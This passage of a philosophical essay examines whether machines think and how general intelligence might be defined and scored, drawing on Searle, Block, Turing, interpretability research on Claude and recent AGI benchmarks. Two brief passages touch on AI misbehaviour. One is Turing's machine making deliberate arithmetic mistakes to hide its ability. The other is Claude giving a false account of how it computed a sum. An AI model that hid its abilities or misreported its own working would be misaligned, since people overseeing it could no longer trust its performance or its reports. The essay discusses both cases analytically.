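In the same survey, Guerzhoy discusses the frame problem, which Jerry Fodor made central to his doubts about computational psychology. Someone who moves a cup of tea across a table knows at once that she has to update her belief about where the tea is, but not her beliefs about its colour or the date of the next election. A program that had to check every belief against every action would never finish, and the general problem is intractable. But people don't always solve it exactly, and Fodor doesn't claim they do. For example, people sometimes put their glasses on top of the car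 and drive away. So the intractability of the exact problem doesn't show that a machine can't solve it about as well as people do, though good shortcuts may be very hard to find.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began to criticise AI in the 1960s, thought that the problem of working out what is relevant arises only for a system that starts with a list of facts. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people don't normally act by applying rules to facts. They have bodies and needs and are always in some situation, so what is relevant stands out to them. A learner may change gear at the speed the instructor gave her, while an experienced driver responds to the sound and feel of the engine without thinking about it.

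This could be a claim about means, that human skill depends on having a body and being involved in a situation. A program that works by rules would then lack human skill even if it drove perfectly well. This may be true, but it is no objection to the coping branch, which doesn't require the machine's skill to work as ours does.

Dreyfus often seems to have meant something stronger, that machines without bodies and needs would not do as well as people in everyday life. This is a claim about results, and its standard is ordinary competence rather than exactness, so critics can't answer it by lowering the standard. They have to look at what machines do. An hour's conversation with a system that has no body counts against the claim, at least for talk. But Dreyfus was right about a good deal, since the successes have come from neural networks, which learn from examples, and hardly at all from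 the explicit rules he attacked.

In a new introduction to the book in 1992, he took neural networks more seriously, but argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared our needs and emotions and had a body like ours. The phrase "as people do" has the same ambiguity. A network that relied on different similarities from the ones we notice might still make good decisions, or it might make serious mistakes whenever it prioritised different things from us. Which happens is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by task.

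The table compares these arguments with Landgrebe and Smith's. It leaves out John Searle's Chinese room argument, in which he accepts the machine's performance and denies only that it understands.

| Argument | What a machine would have to match | Effect of relaxing the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith | The human neurocognitive system, closely enough to emulate it | Defeats the argument unless emulation is the only route |
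| Van Rooij and colleagues | Human behaviour, slightly more often than chance | Almost none; the weak point is the step from arbitrary data to human behaviour |
| Lucas and Penrose | Every mathematical truth that people can establish | Defeats the argument |
| Fodor | The human ability to tell which beliefs an action affects | Removes the proof of intractability but leaves a practical difficulty |
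| Dreyfus, on means | The way human skill works | Defeats the argument as an objection to the coping branch |
| Dreyfus, on results | Ordinary competence in everyday life | None; the answer depends on what machines turn out to do |

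## Whether partial or alien competence counts as thinking

John Searle used his Chinese room argument to warn against crediting a machine with understanding just because it performs well. Alan Turing worried about the opposite mistake of denying that a machine thinks merely because it thinks in an unfamiliar way.

Equivalence standards can lead to either mistake, depending on whether people treat them as sufficient for thinking, so that whatever meets the standard thinks, or as necessary, so that whatever fails it doesn't. Critics have objected to both uses of behavioural equivalence.

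### Turing's objection to his own test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) gives sample questions for his imitation game, including a request to add 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds, the witness answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721, and forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens to the hundreds would produce this error. Turing doesn't remark on the mistake there, but he later explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

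To do well in Turing's imitation game, a machine has to hide any ability that exceeds people's, and Turing saw that this might be unfair. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, but nobody would conclude that he can't think. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but lose the game because it differs greatly from what a man does. Turing calls this objection "a very strong one", but he sets it aside because he wants to draw conclusions only from success. If a machine plays the game well, it doesn't matter that other machines might think without being able to play it.

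This is a good answer, but it doesn't settle whether those other machines think. A machine that added instantly, without disguising its speed, would fail the test the first time it was asked to add. Similarly, GPT-4.5 passed for a person much more often when instructed to play a character, though nobody supposes the instructions made it able to think.

Robert French made the objection into a thought experiment in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He imagines an island where seagulls are the only things anyone has ever seen fly. The islanders can't agree on a definition of flight, so they settle on a test. Experts watch two radar screens, one tracking a seagull and the other a machine. If they can't tell which is which, the machine counts as flying. Helicopters and bats would fail this test.

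French argues that the Turing test has the same fault. A test that compares candidates with a single example also tests for features of the example that are irrelevant to the ability in question. He thinks an interrogator can always find such features in humans, because human thought depends on countless unconscious associations that come from having a human body and life. For example, she might ask whether "Flugly" would be a better name for a teddy bear or for a glamorous film star. People largely agree on such things without being able to say why. A machine that had never had a childhood would reveal itself through its answers, however intelligent it was.

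The obvious reply is Turing's own, that failing the test proves nothing. French accepts this but thinks the test is nearly useless, because only something that had lived as a human being could pass. This prediction has not held up well, since language models have picked up a great many human associations from text without having lived as human beings. But his point about single examples doesn't depend on the prediction, and it is a good reason not to treat behavioural equivalence as necessary for thinking. It doesn't establish which differences from human beings are irrelevant, though, and this is harder to decide for thought than for flight.

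### The Chinese room

In an argument published in 1980, Searle imagines himself, a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a book of rules written in English. People outside pass in Chinese writing. He looks up the symbols by their shapes, follows the rules and passes other symbols out. The rules are so good that people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer following the same rules would do just what he does, so Searle concludes that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

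He later put the reasoning into premises. In paraphrase:

- **S1.** Programs are purely formal, which means that they work on symbols by their shapes and not by what they mean.
- **S2.** Minds have contents, since thoughts are about things.
- **S3.** Manipulating symbols by their shapes is not enough to give them meaning.
- **S4.** Therefore running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Searle's Chinese room argument is meant to support S3. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle is arguing against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. He does not object to "weak AI", which uses computers to simulate thought as meteorologists use them to simulate the weather.

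The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates a narrow conclusion, that passing the Turing test doesn't prove understanding, from a broad one, that minds result from biological processes and aren't computational systems. The broad conclusion would also count against role equivalence, since, according to the encyclopedia, Searle hoped to refute functionalism. Critics suggested that the rules might simulate every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered that a man could carry out that simulation by opening and closing valves in a huge system of water pipes and still understand no Chinese. On his view, even a program that ran the brain's own algorithm might not think, so resolving the long dispute about whether anyone can emulate a brain on a computer would not settle whether the computer understands.

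The most common reply is that Searle is only a part of the system, and the system as a whole might understand Chinese, just as a person understands English although none of her neurons does. Searle answers that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Searle's answer is less decisive than it looks, because it assumes that any understanding in the man's head must be his in the ordinary way, which is part of what the reply denies. If someone asked him in English what he had just been discussing, he would have no idea, but if asked in Chinese, he would give an excellent summary. It is not absurd to say that his head now contains two sets of mental states with little access to each other.

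The story also makes it hard to judge what the system would be like. A language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word or part of a word it produces. A man doing one per second, without sleeping, would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single word. This suggests that intuitions about a man with a rule book are a poor guide, though it doesn't show that the system understands.

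In the robot reply, critics put the room inside a robot, where a camera supplies some of the symbols and others control the limbs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, Searle says that he would still only be following rules for symbols, and that making this reply means giving up the claim that thinking is nothing but symbol manipulation. Many defenders of AI could happily give up that claim. They would then accept that a program's symbols mean something only if the program has the right connections to the world, which engineers might be able to provide.

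Turing had already answered the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who denied that a machine equals a brain unless it writes sonnets because of what it feels. Turing says that this view, taken to the extreme, implies that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same would then go for other people. This answer works less well against Searle, because he isn't a sceptic about minds in general and his reason for doubt applies to programs but not to people.

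### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block's argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) is narrower and harder to reject. Block imagines a team of programmers who write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour and store them all in a machine. When a judge types a first message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth, and so on. The machine would converse sensibly on any subject, but Block thinks it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, because it only looks things up, and that any intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers. If he is right, sensible behaviour isn't enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces that behaviour.

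Turing considered a cruder machine of this kind, a switch-operated recording of someone reading a sonnet. He thought an oral examination would expose the trick. An examiner might ask the machine why its poem mentions a summer's day and not a spring day, and it would have to answer that "spring" wouldn't scan. Block's machine passes this examination too, since the question and a good answer are in the table.

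The main reply is that nobody could build it. Suppose that the judge types 2,000 characters in the hour, using an alphabet of 30. The number of things the judge might type is

$$30^{2000} \approx 10^{2954}$$

and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Most of those strings are gibberish, but the machine must answer gibberish too, and the sensible ones alone are far too many to store. Anything that really converses for an hour must therefore work in some other way, and passing the test remains good evidence of intelligence. Block can accept this. His claim is about what intelligence is, and for that purpose an impossible machine is as good as a possible one.

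Drew McDermott, who wrote the most thorough paper on such programs, replies that if a computational model of a human mind is possible, one could in principle convert it automatically into a table, much as programmers store results to avoid recalculating them. He argues that nobody who granted mental states to the original program could simply dismiss the table. But if thinking requires working out an answer, the thinking took place while the table was being compiled, and the finished machine only reads out the results.

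Block's machine separates two standards that Searle rejects together. It has behavioural equivalence with a sensible person for an hour but no role equivalence, since its only relevant internal state is its place in the table. Nothing in it corresponds to a belief that could combine with other beliefs. A functionalist can therefore agree with Block while disagreeing with Searle. But she then has to look inside a machine to find out whether it thinks, which almost nobody could do for a language model until recently.

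### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable, and traced how some features activate others. In one case, they studied the sum 36 + 59 and considered two obvious possibilities. The model might have memorised the answer, which is less far-fetched here than in Block's story because there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. Or it might use the method children learn at school.

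They found instead that the model uses several paths at once. Along one, features for numbers of roughly the right size lead to a feature for sums near 92. Along another, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The two results together settle the answer. If $r$ is the rough estimate and $s$ is the true sum, then whenever

$$|r - s| < 5$$

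$s$ is the only number with the right last digit that lies within 5 of $r$. Near 92, the numbers ending in 5 are 85, 95 and 105, and only 95 is close enough.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own internal method for calculating them.

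The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also activates when nobody has asked the model to add. In a list of academic references, it was active when the model had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's answer changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does what they say it does. Anthropic warns that the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short questions, and that some of what it reveals may be an artefact of the tools.

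Other models seem to add in other ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three medium-sized models that represent numbers along a helix and add by a kind of rotation. On a clock face with ten hours, for example, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, describes a model that adds on several such circles at once. By contrast, the small networks in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), which learned only arithmetic, calculate which digits produce a carry, much as a child does.

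### What the standards conclude

Claude's addition is not strongly equivalent to a schoolchild's, because nothing on the traced paths corresponds to carrying the 1. But many adults wouldn't carry the 1 either. They would solve 36 + 59 by adding 36 + 60 and subtracting 1. Their method isn't strongly equivalent to the child's, yet nobody infers that only one of them is thinking. Strong equivalence to a particular human method is therefore too strict to be a necessary condition for thinking.

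Behavioural equivalence would require the model to make the same mistakes as a person. If its rough estimate were too far off, its answer would probably be wrong by exactly ten. For 36 + 59 it might answer 85, which is also what a child gets by forgetting to carry. But 31 + 52 involves no carrying, so a model that answered 73 or 93 would be making a mistake that the school method doesn't explain.

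The person and the model are role-equivalent at a coarse level of detail but not at a finer one. In both, some state represents the result and is available for further use. When researchers gave Claude the expression (4 + 5) × 3, it computed 9 internally and used that to reach 27. But a person who says she carried the 1 usually says so because she did, while the model's account of its method doesn't come from the working it actually did.

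It is easy to show that a system matches human performance on sums of this size, but that shows almost nothing about thinking, because a pocket calculator can do the same. If performance is evidence of thought, it must cover a wide enough range that looking things up and other narrow tricks are implausible explanations.

Claude's false explanation poses a problem for Turing's oral examination, which depends on asking the machine to explain itself. But an explanation can justify an answer or report how someone reached it, and Claude's is a good justification of 95 even though it is a false report. Turing's examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, which calls for a justification, so the examination can still reveal whether the machine grasps the reasons for its answer.

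People also give false reports of their own mental processes. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose between identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned the position. Rapaport makes the same comparison with split-brain patients, who invent reasons for actions that the speaking half of the brain didn't start. If thinking required a true account of one's own mental processes, people would often fail to think.

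### Thinking in degrees

Much human understanding is partial. A three-year-old may recite the numbers up to ten and hand over two toys when asked for two, but grab a handful when asked for four. She knows something about numbers, but it would be odd to say that she can count, so psychologists describe which parts of the skill she has. Rapaport cites the philosopher Keith Gunderson's remark that "Can machines think?" isn't a yes-or-no question, and adds that "cognition" is vague too. Some answers are still better than others, just as some people are clearly bald even though "bald" is vague.

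Researchers who study animals have long had to judge partial and unfamiliar minds, and they have both overestimated and underestimated them. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse had been responding to tiny movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number. He had performance parity with a schoolchild only while someone who knew the answer stood in front of him, because his skill was in reading people rather than in arithmetic.

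Such cases encouraged a rule that Conwy Lloyd Morgan had proposed in 1894 against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. Rapaport points out that caution about anthropomorphism, which wrongly ascribes a human property to an animal, can lead to the opposite mistake of wrongly denying one. Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss call this mistake "anthropectomy", and Rapaport applies the term to AI.

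The psychologist Chaz Firestone explains in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) why failures can mislead as much as successes. He borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. English speakers know the rule that makes "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" grammatical, as they can show given time and a pencil. They stumble over the sentence because they lack the memory to apply the rule quickly.

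Firestone's own research provides an example. Neural networks confidently classify some patterns that look like television static or abstract art as everyday objects. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou asked people to guess which label a machine had given to such a picture, they did better than chance, so they could see some resemblance too. Critics had taken the networks' answers as proof that they see nothing as people do. But the network had to choose from a fixed list of labels, with no option for a pattern that looked a bit like an armadillo but obviously wasn't one. Firestone recommends comparing people and machines under similar constraints, by limiting people as the machine is limited or the other way round.

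Addition shows the value and limits of this advice. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* reports that only 7% of 180 language models could add reliably, mostly with the help of external tools, and suggests that the models haven't truly learned arithmetic. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), one reason for such failures is that language models write from left to right, whereas carrying goes from right to left. For example, 5,555 + 4,444 is 9,999, but 5,555 + 4,445 is 10,000, so the last digits of the two numbers can decide the first digit of the answer. A person who had to write the first digit without any working would make mistakes too. If a model succeeds when it can write the digits in reverse, its earlier failure was one of performance.

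A child who has mastered carrying can add numbers of any length, given enough paper. A model that can only combine a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit may have no method that extends to twenty digits. If it still fails with every reasonable aid, it probably lacks the competence. Anyone who blames performance instead should be able to say under what conditions the competence would appear, since otherwise the excuse would cover any failure.

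Cameron Buckner, a philosopher who has written on both animals and machines, thinks that comparisons also go wrong when we measure other minds against an inflated picture of our own, a mistake he calls "anthropofabulation." *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021) argues that critics of neural networks often make this mistake. For instance, they complain that a network needs a million pictures to learn what a child learns from a few. But people move their eyes about three times a second, so a child who is awake for twelve hours a day gets nearly 50 million glimpses of the world in a year. Most of those glimpses show the same few rooms, though, so this comparison could make the network look better than it is. Buckner asks critics to check first whether people would pass the tests they set for machines, but he doesn't claim that networks are as good as people.

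### Whether language models know anything

Landgrebe and Smith don't think language models have even partial understanding. In their reply to the symposium on their book, they say these models understand neither what people type nor what they produce, because they know nothing and merely compute the most likely sequence of symbols. They compare the things a model writes about to characters in fiction, which have only the properties the author mentioned. The model's inventions can also have contradictory properties, somewhat as Dr Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his leg in another.

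Rapaport has a good reply to the claim that a model is "merely" predicting words. If somebody asks what he is doing and he says he is firing neurons, his answer is true, but he is also writing an essay by firing those neurons. Likewise, a model might answer a question by predicting words, because a true description at the lowest level doesn't rule out a true description at a higher one.

Experiments can partly settle whether the higher description is true of language models. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active as an intermediate step before Claude answered Austin. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The stored answers in Block's machine don't depend on any intermediate step that one could change. A state that stands for Texas and combines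 with other information to produce the right capital plays at least part of the role of a belief.

The same research shows how limited this knowledge may be. By default, Claude declines to answer questions about people, but features that respond to familiar names suppress this default. When the researchers activated such features for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model said that he played chess. The same error seems to occur without intervention when a model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. So the model has a mechanism that roughly tracks what it knows but sometimes fails. This supports Landgrebe and Smith's complaint about unreliable inventions, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the models know nothing at all.

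Landgrebe and Smith could reply that real knowledge requires contact with the world, not just text. That reply is stronger for things that words convey badly, such as the taste of a pear, than for facts such as Austin being the capital of Texas, which most people learn from a book, a map or a teacher.

Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, sets out the problem as three claims that can't all be true: (1) whatever passes the Turing test can think; (2) current language models pass it; and (3) current language models don't think, because they are "stochastic parrots", Emily Bender and colleagues' phrase for systems that string words together by probability without regard to meaning. Searle would reject the first claim, while Landgrebe and Smith could reject the first or the second.

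In a January 2026 paper, Rapaport argues that the Turing test describes how people will react to a machine that seems to think, and was never meant to reveal what thinking is. He compares the interrogator to a judge in a cooking contest, whose verdict depends on her own tastes as well as on the dish. The interrogator sees only the machine's answers, so how the machine produces them makes no difference to the verdict. Ordinary users, whom he calls credulous judges, already treat language models as intelligent, but experts who question the models closely do not. Rapaport sides with the experts for now, though he allows that the models may have an alien kind of intelligence.

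He lists eighteen things a sceptical judge should look for, including asking real questions, making and carrying out plans, revising beliefs, remembering earlier conversations, caring about truth and having a model of the world. His view leaves room for partial intelligence because a machine needn't have all of them, or have any to the highest degree. He also expects the list to become outdated quickly, and some of it already has. He finds no evidence that language models make plans of their own, even for what they are about to write. But Anthropic had found that Claude, when completing a couplet, chose a rhyming word before it began the line and wrote towards it. When the researchers suppressed the planned word, "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This is planning, though far simpler than planning a week.

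Several items on the list are hard to reconcile with the claim that only output matters. Rapaport objects that language models seem to revise their beliefs but don't use a belief-revision module to do it, and that they answer questions without an explicit model of the world. A judge who sees only the output can't check either point. Rapaport might say that such modules matter because the output is unreliable without them. In that case, the judge should test for reliability and leave the choice of mechanism to the engineers.

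Buckner's worry applies here too. Rapaport says that the sceptical judge implicitly compares the machine with an "ideally" intelligent human, one who has most or all of the listed features. Few people care about truth as steadily as the list requires, and few notice and correct their own biases, which is also on the list. Rapaport concedes that bias is a problem for humans as well. A machine that fails this comparison may still think as well as many people do.

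The comparison to cookery also has a limit. A dish that every judge enjoys is a good dish, or near enough, but judges can agree about what an animal can do and be wrong. Before Pfungst did his experiments, a commission of experts examined Clever Hans and found no trickery, yet the horse couldn't add. They could have discovered this by asking him questions to which they didn't know the answers.

Rapaport recommends treating what a language model writes with the same caution one should apply to what people write, whether or not the model thinks. When he searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI summary merged two people with the same name and described Grier as an actor, a comedian and an associate professor of science and technology policy. A careful human researcher could have made the same mistake, and a reader would have had to check it in the same way.

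## Whether partial or alien competence counts as general intelligence

Someone might accept that a language model thinks to some degree and still deny that it has general intelligence. A chess program can play very well and be unable to do anything else. General intelligence requires breadth, but people disagree about how much, at what level of skill, and whether great strengths in some areas can make up for complete failures in others.

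### What the definitions require

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gives the definition that relies least on assumptions about human beings. Landgrebe and Smith reject it as too weak. An agent's score is $\sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$, the sum of its expected rewards in all environments, with more weight on those that a short program can describe. $E$ is the set of environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes environment $\mu$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a ten-bit description counts as much as 1,024 with twenty-bit descriptions.

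Nothing in the formula refers to people, so alien competence counts in full. But the formula only ranks agents and sets no threshold for general intelligence. Nobody can calculate an exact score, because no algorithm can compute $K(\mu)$ for every environment. And since very simple environments get most of the weight, a high score might not show that an agent would be competent in a kitchen or a law court.

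Landgrebe and Smith's example of the hunting predator doesn't refute the formula by itself, because a program can describe a changing world, as many video games do. Their objection depends on the broader claim that no program could describe a real animal's surroundings well enough. If that is true, the real world isn't in $E$, and even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee competence in it.

OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This is stricter than performance parity because the systems have to do better than people, but looser because "most" leaves room for large gaps. Whether a system qualifies also depends on the economy. If machines took over some kind of work and its price collapsed, that work might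 count for less, even though the machines' abilities hadn't changed. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became clear that robots would keep struggling with laundry and doorknobs, though the charter's wording doesn't exclude such tasks.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, judges machines by what they can do, so a machine can qualify without thinking as people do or understanding anything. The paper rates performance separately from generality. An "Emerging" AGI does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better, while a "Competent" one reaches at least the median of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks. The next two levels begin at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the highest requires outperforming everyone. According to *What General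 Intelligence Requires* (2026), the paper classified language models as Emerging and held that no deployed system had reached the Competent level.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, thinks that definitions of this kind measure the wrong thing. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument, benchmarks measure skill, and developers can buy skill with enough training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. For a single task, and leaving out several details, his measure grows with

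$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Chollet's measure of intelligence is a ratio. The numerator is larger when the task differs more from what the system has practised, and the denominator counts the relevant knowledge built into the system and what it has learned since. Suppose two machines become equally good at a new card game, one after 100 games and the other after 100,000. If they started with the same built-in knowledge, the first counts as more intelligent, even though nobody could tell them apart by their play. So Chollet's standard depends on a machine's history, though not on whether it works like a brain.

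Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) similarly admire doing "more with less" by carrying general ideas from one field to another. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) replies that human intelligence may consist mainly of brittle expertise in separate fields. If so, a machine made of millions of specialised modules should also count as generally intelligent. The demand for equal treatment is fair, but it rests on an empirical claim about people. Even if that claim is true, the machine would need some way of choosing among its modules and of handling situations where none of them applies.

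### Ten areas of human cognition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed standard, defining an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. It bases its measurements on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on many mental tests vary together. It adapts such tests to machines in ten areas, leaving out physical skills. Each area is worth 10 points, and a machine that scores all 100 counts as an AGI.

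| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are out of date because developers have released several generations of models since GPT-5, but they are still a good example of an uneven profile. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be very strange in a person.

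The theory has a long record, but it describes patterns among people. Someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, so a short test can indicate a wider ability. This may not hold for a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also separates the theory, which was not designed to judge AI, from later decisions about how to adapt the tests, how to weight the areas and when to call a system AGI.

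One of these decisions directly affects alien competence. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test underlying abilities, not tasks that a machine might solve by compensating for a weakness. Their examples of such compensation, which they call a "capability contortion", include feeding a model a huge amount of text because it can't remember last week, or letting it search the web because it can't reliably recall facts. They say that these workarounds are expensive and fail when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. If that is right, tests of longer tasks would show it. But if a workaround did as well as memory, marking it down would require the machine to succeed in roughly the human way, even though people aren't considered less intelligent for using aids such as diaries.

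### How aggregation decides the verdict

Imagine two machines. One scores 100 in nine areas and 0 in the tenth, and the other scores 80 in all ten. To compare them, one has to combine the scores. The arithmetic mean adds them and divides by ten, while the geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root:

$$A = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_{10}}{10} \qquad\qquad G = \left(s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_{10}\right)^{1/10}$$

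| Machine | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine areas at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten areas at 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The uneven machine scores ten points higher than the other machine on the arithmetic mean but eighty points lower on the geometric mean, although only the method of averaging differs between the two columns.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues against the arithmetic mean because it lets strengths hide complete failures. He uses a family of averages that runs from the arithmetic mean through the geometric mean to the harmonic mean, penalizing low scores more heavily along the way. He gives GPT-5 58 on the arithmetic mean (one point more than in the table above), 16 on the geometric mean and 0 on the harmonic mean. On his own measure, which averages the scores across the whole range, GPT-5 gets 24 and GPT-4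 gets 7.

GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0 because one of its scores is zero. Fourati gets 16 by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends heavily on which number is used. With the scores in the table above, replacing the zero with 0.0001% gives a geometric mean of about 15, while replacing it with 1% gives about 39, though no memory test could plausibly distinguish 0.0001% from 1%. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score to 30%, an improvement Fourati also considers, would take its arithmetic mean from 57 to 60 and its true geometric mean from 0 to about 54.

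Fourati supports his measure by noting that its score of 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence because the percentages measure different things. His recalculation of the separate areas is stronger evidence. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is a weighted average of several abilities, including a zero for working out unstated rules from feedback. Using a weighted geometric mean instead lowers the score to 19%, and using an unweighted one lowers it to 5%.

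The definitions favour different rules:

| Standard | How it combines abilities | Effect of one complete failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Weighted sum over environments | Success elsewhere can make up for it |
| OpenAI's charter | Better than people at most valuable work | None, if the rest is still most of the work |
| *Levels of AGI* | Level reached on most tasks | Little, if it affects few tasks |
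| Chollet | Average efficiency over a range of tasks | Lowers the average |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Arithmetic mean for the score, but 100 for AGI | Costs ten points and rules out AGI |
| Fourati | Average over increasingly strict means | Lowers the score heavily |

Hendrycks and colleagues' verdict on whether a machine is AGI would be the same under any of these means. No area can score above its maximum, so a machine reaches 100 overall only if it gets the maximum score in every area. The choice of mean affects only how close a machine seems to be to AGI. They also warn that a machine with 90 points and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

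Landgrebe and Smith's coping branch gives no rule, but one can ask which of the two machines would cope better. Suppose a machine's score in an area is its chance of success there, a job requires success in several areas chosen at random, and success in each area is independent of success in the others.

| Areas the job needs | Uneven machine succeeds | Even machine succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
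| 3 | 70% | 51% |
| 8 | 20% | 17% |
| 9 | 10% | 13% |
| 10 | 0% | 11% |

The uneven machine is better at every kind of job that needs eight areas or fewer, even though the geometric mean of its scores is 0. But real jobs don't draw on areas at random. Most employers will never notice if the machine lacks musical judgement, but if it can't remember the previous day, it will fail at nearly every job that lasts more than a day, unless somebody finds a good workaround. The right way to combine scores for a given purpose is therefore partly a matter of fact, because it depends on how often the work needs each ability.

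In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and for the rest of his life he could form almost no lasting memories of new events. Two years after the operation, he scored above average on an intelligence test. He couldn't live independently, but it would be strange to say that he had no general intelligence. Similarly, a score of 0 for auditory processing doesn't mean that a deaf woman lacks general intelligence. So a person can have general intelligence, as people ordinarily use the term, despite a gap severe enough to prevent them from living independently.

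According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing test*, Umang Bhatt and his co-authors propose in *Science* that evaluators should ask whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, and stop measuring progress on a single scale towards the human level. This is sensible advice for anyone who wants to use a machine. It doesn't settle the dispute over what counts as AGI, but it may make that dispute less important.

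### The argument that AGI has already arrived

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. They start from the common idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They rely on clear cases, such as people (who have general intelligence) and pocket calculators (which don't), rather than an exact threshold, which would be arbitrary.

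Much of their argument is about what general intelligence doesn't require. Erika Johnson, in the University of California's account of the comment, lists four things:

- **Perfection.** Even experts make mistakes in their own fields.
- **Universality.** No individual can do every cognitive task.
- **Similarity to humans.** The human brain is only one kind of cognitive architecture.
- **Superintelligence.** A machine doesn't have to surpass people.

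They describe three tiers of evidence for the positive case. The lowest is adequate conversation, as in the Turing test. The next includes winning gold medals in olympiads, solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They hold that the leading models meet the first two, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

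Their case against requiring perfection is convincing, because a standard that no human meets cannot be a standard of human-level intelligence. It also agrees with Rapaport's reply to Landgrebe and Smith. Their reasons for not requiring similarity to humans agree with most of the definitions above, including the one in *Levels of AGI*.

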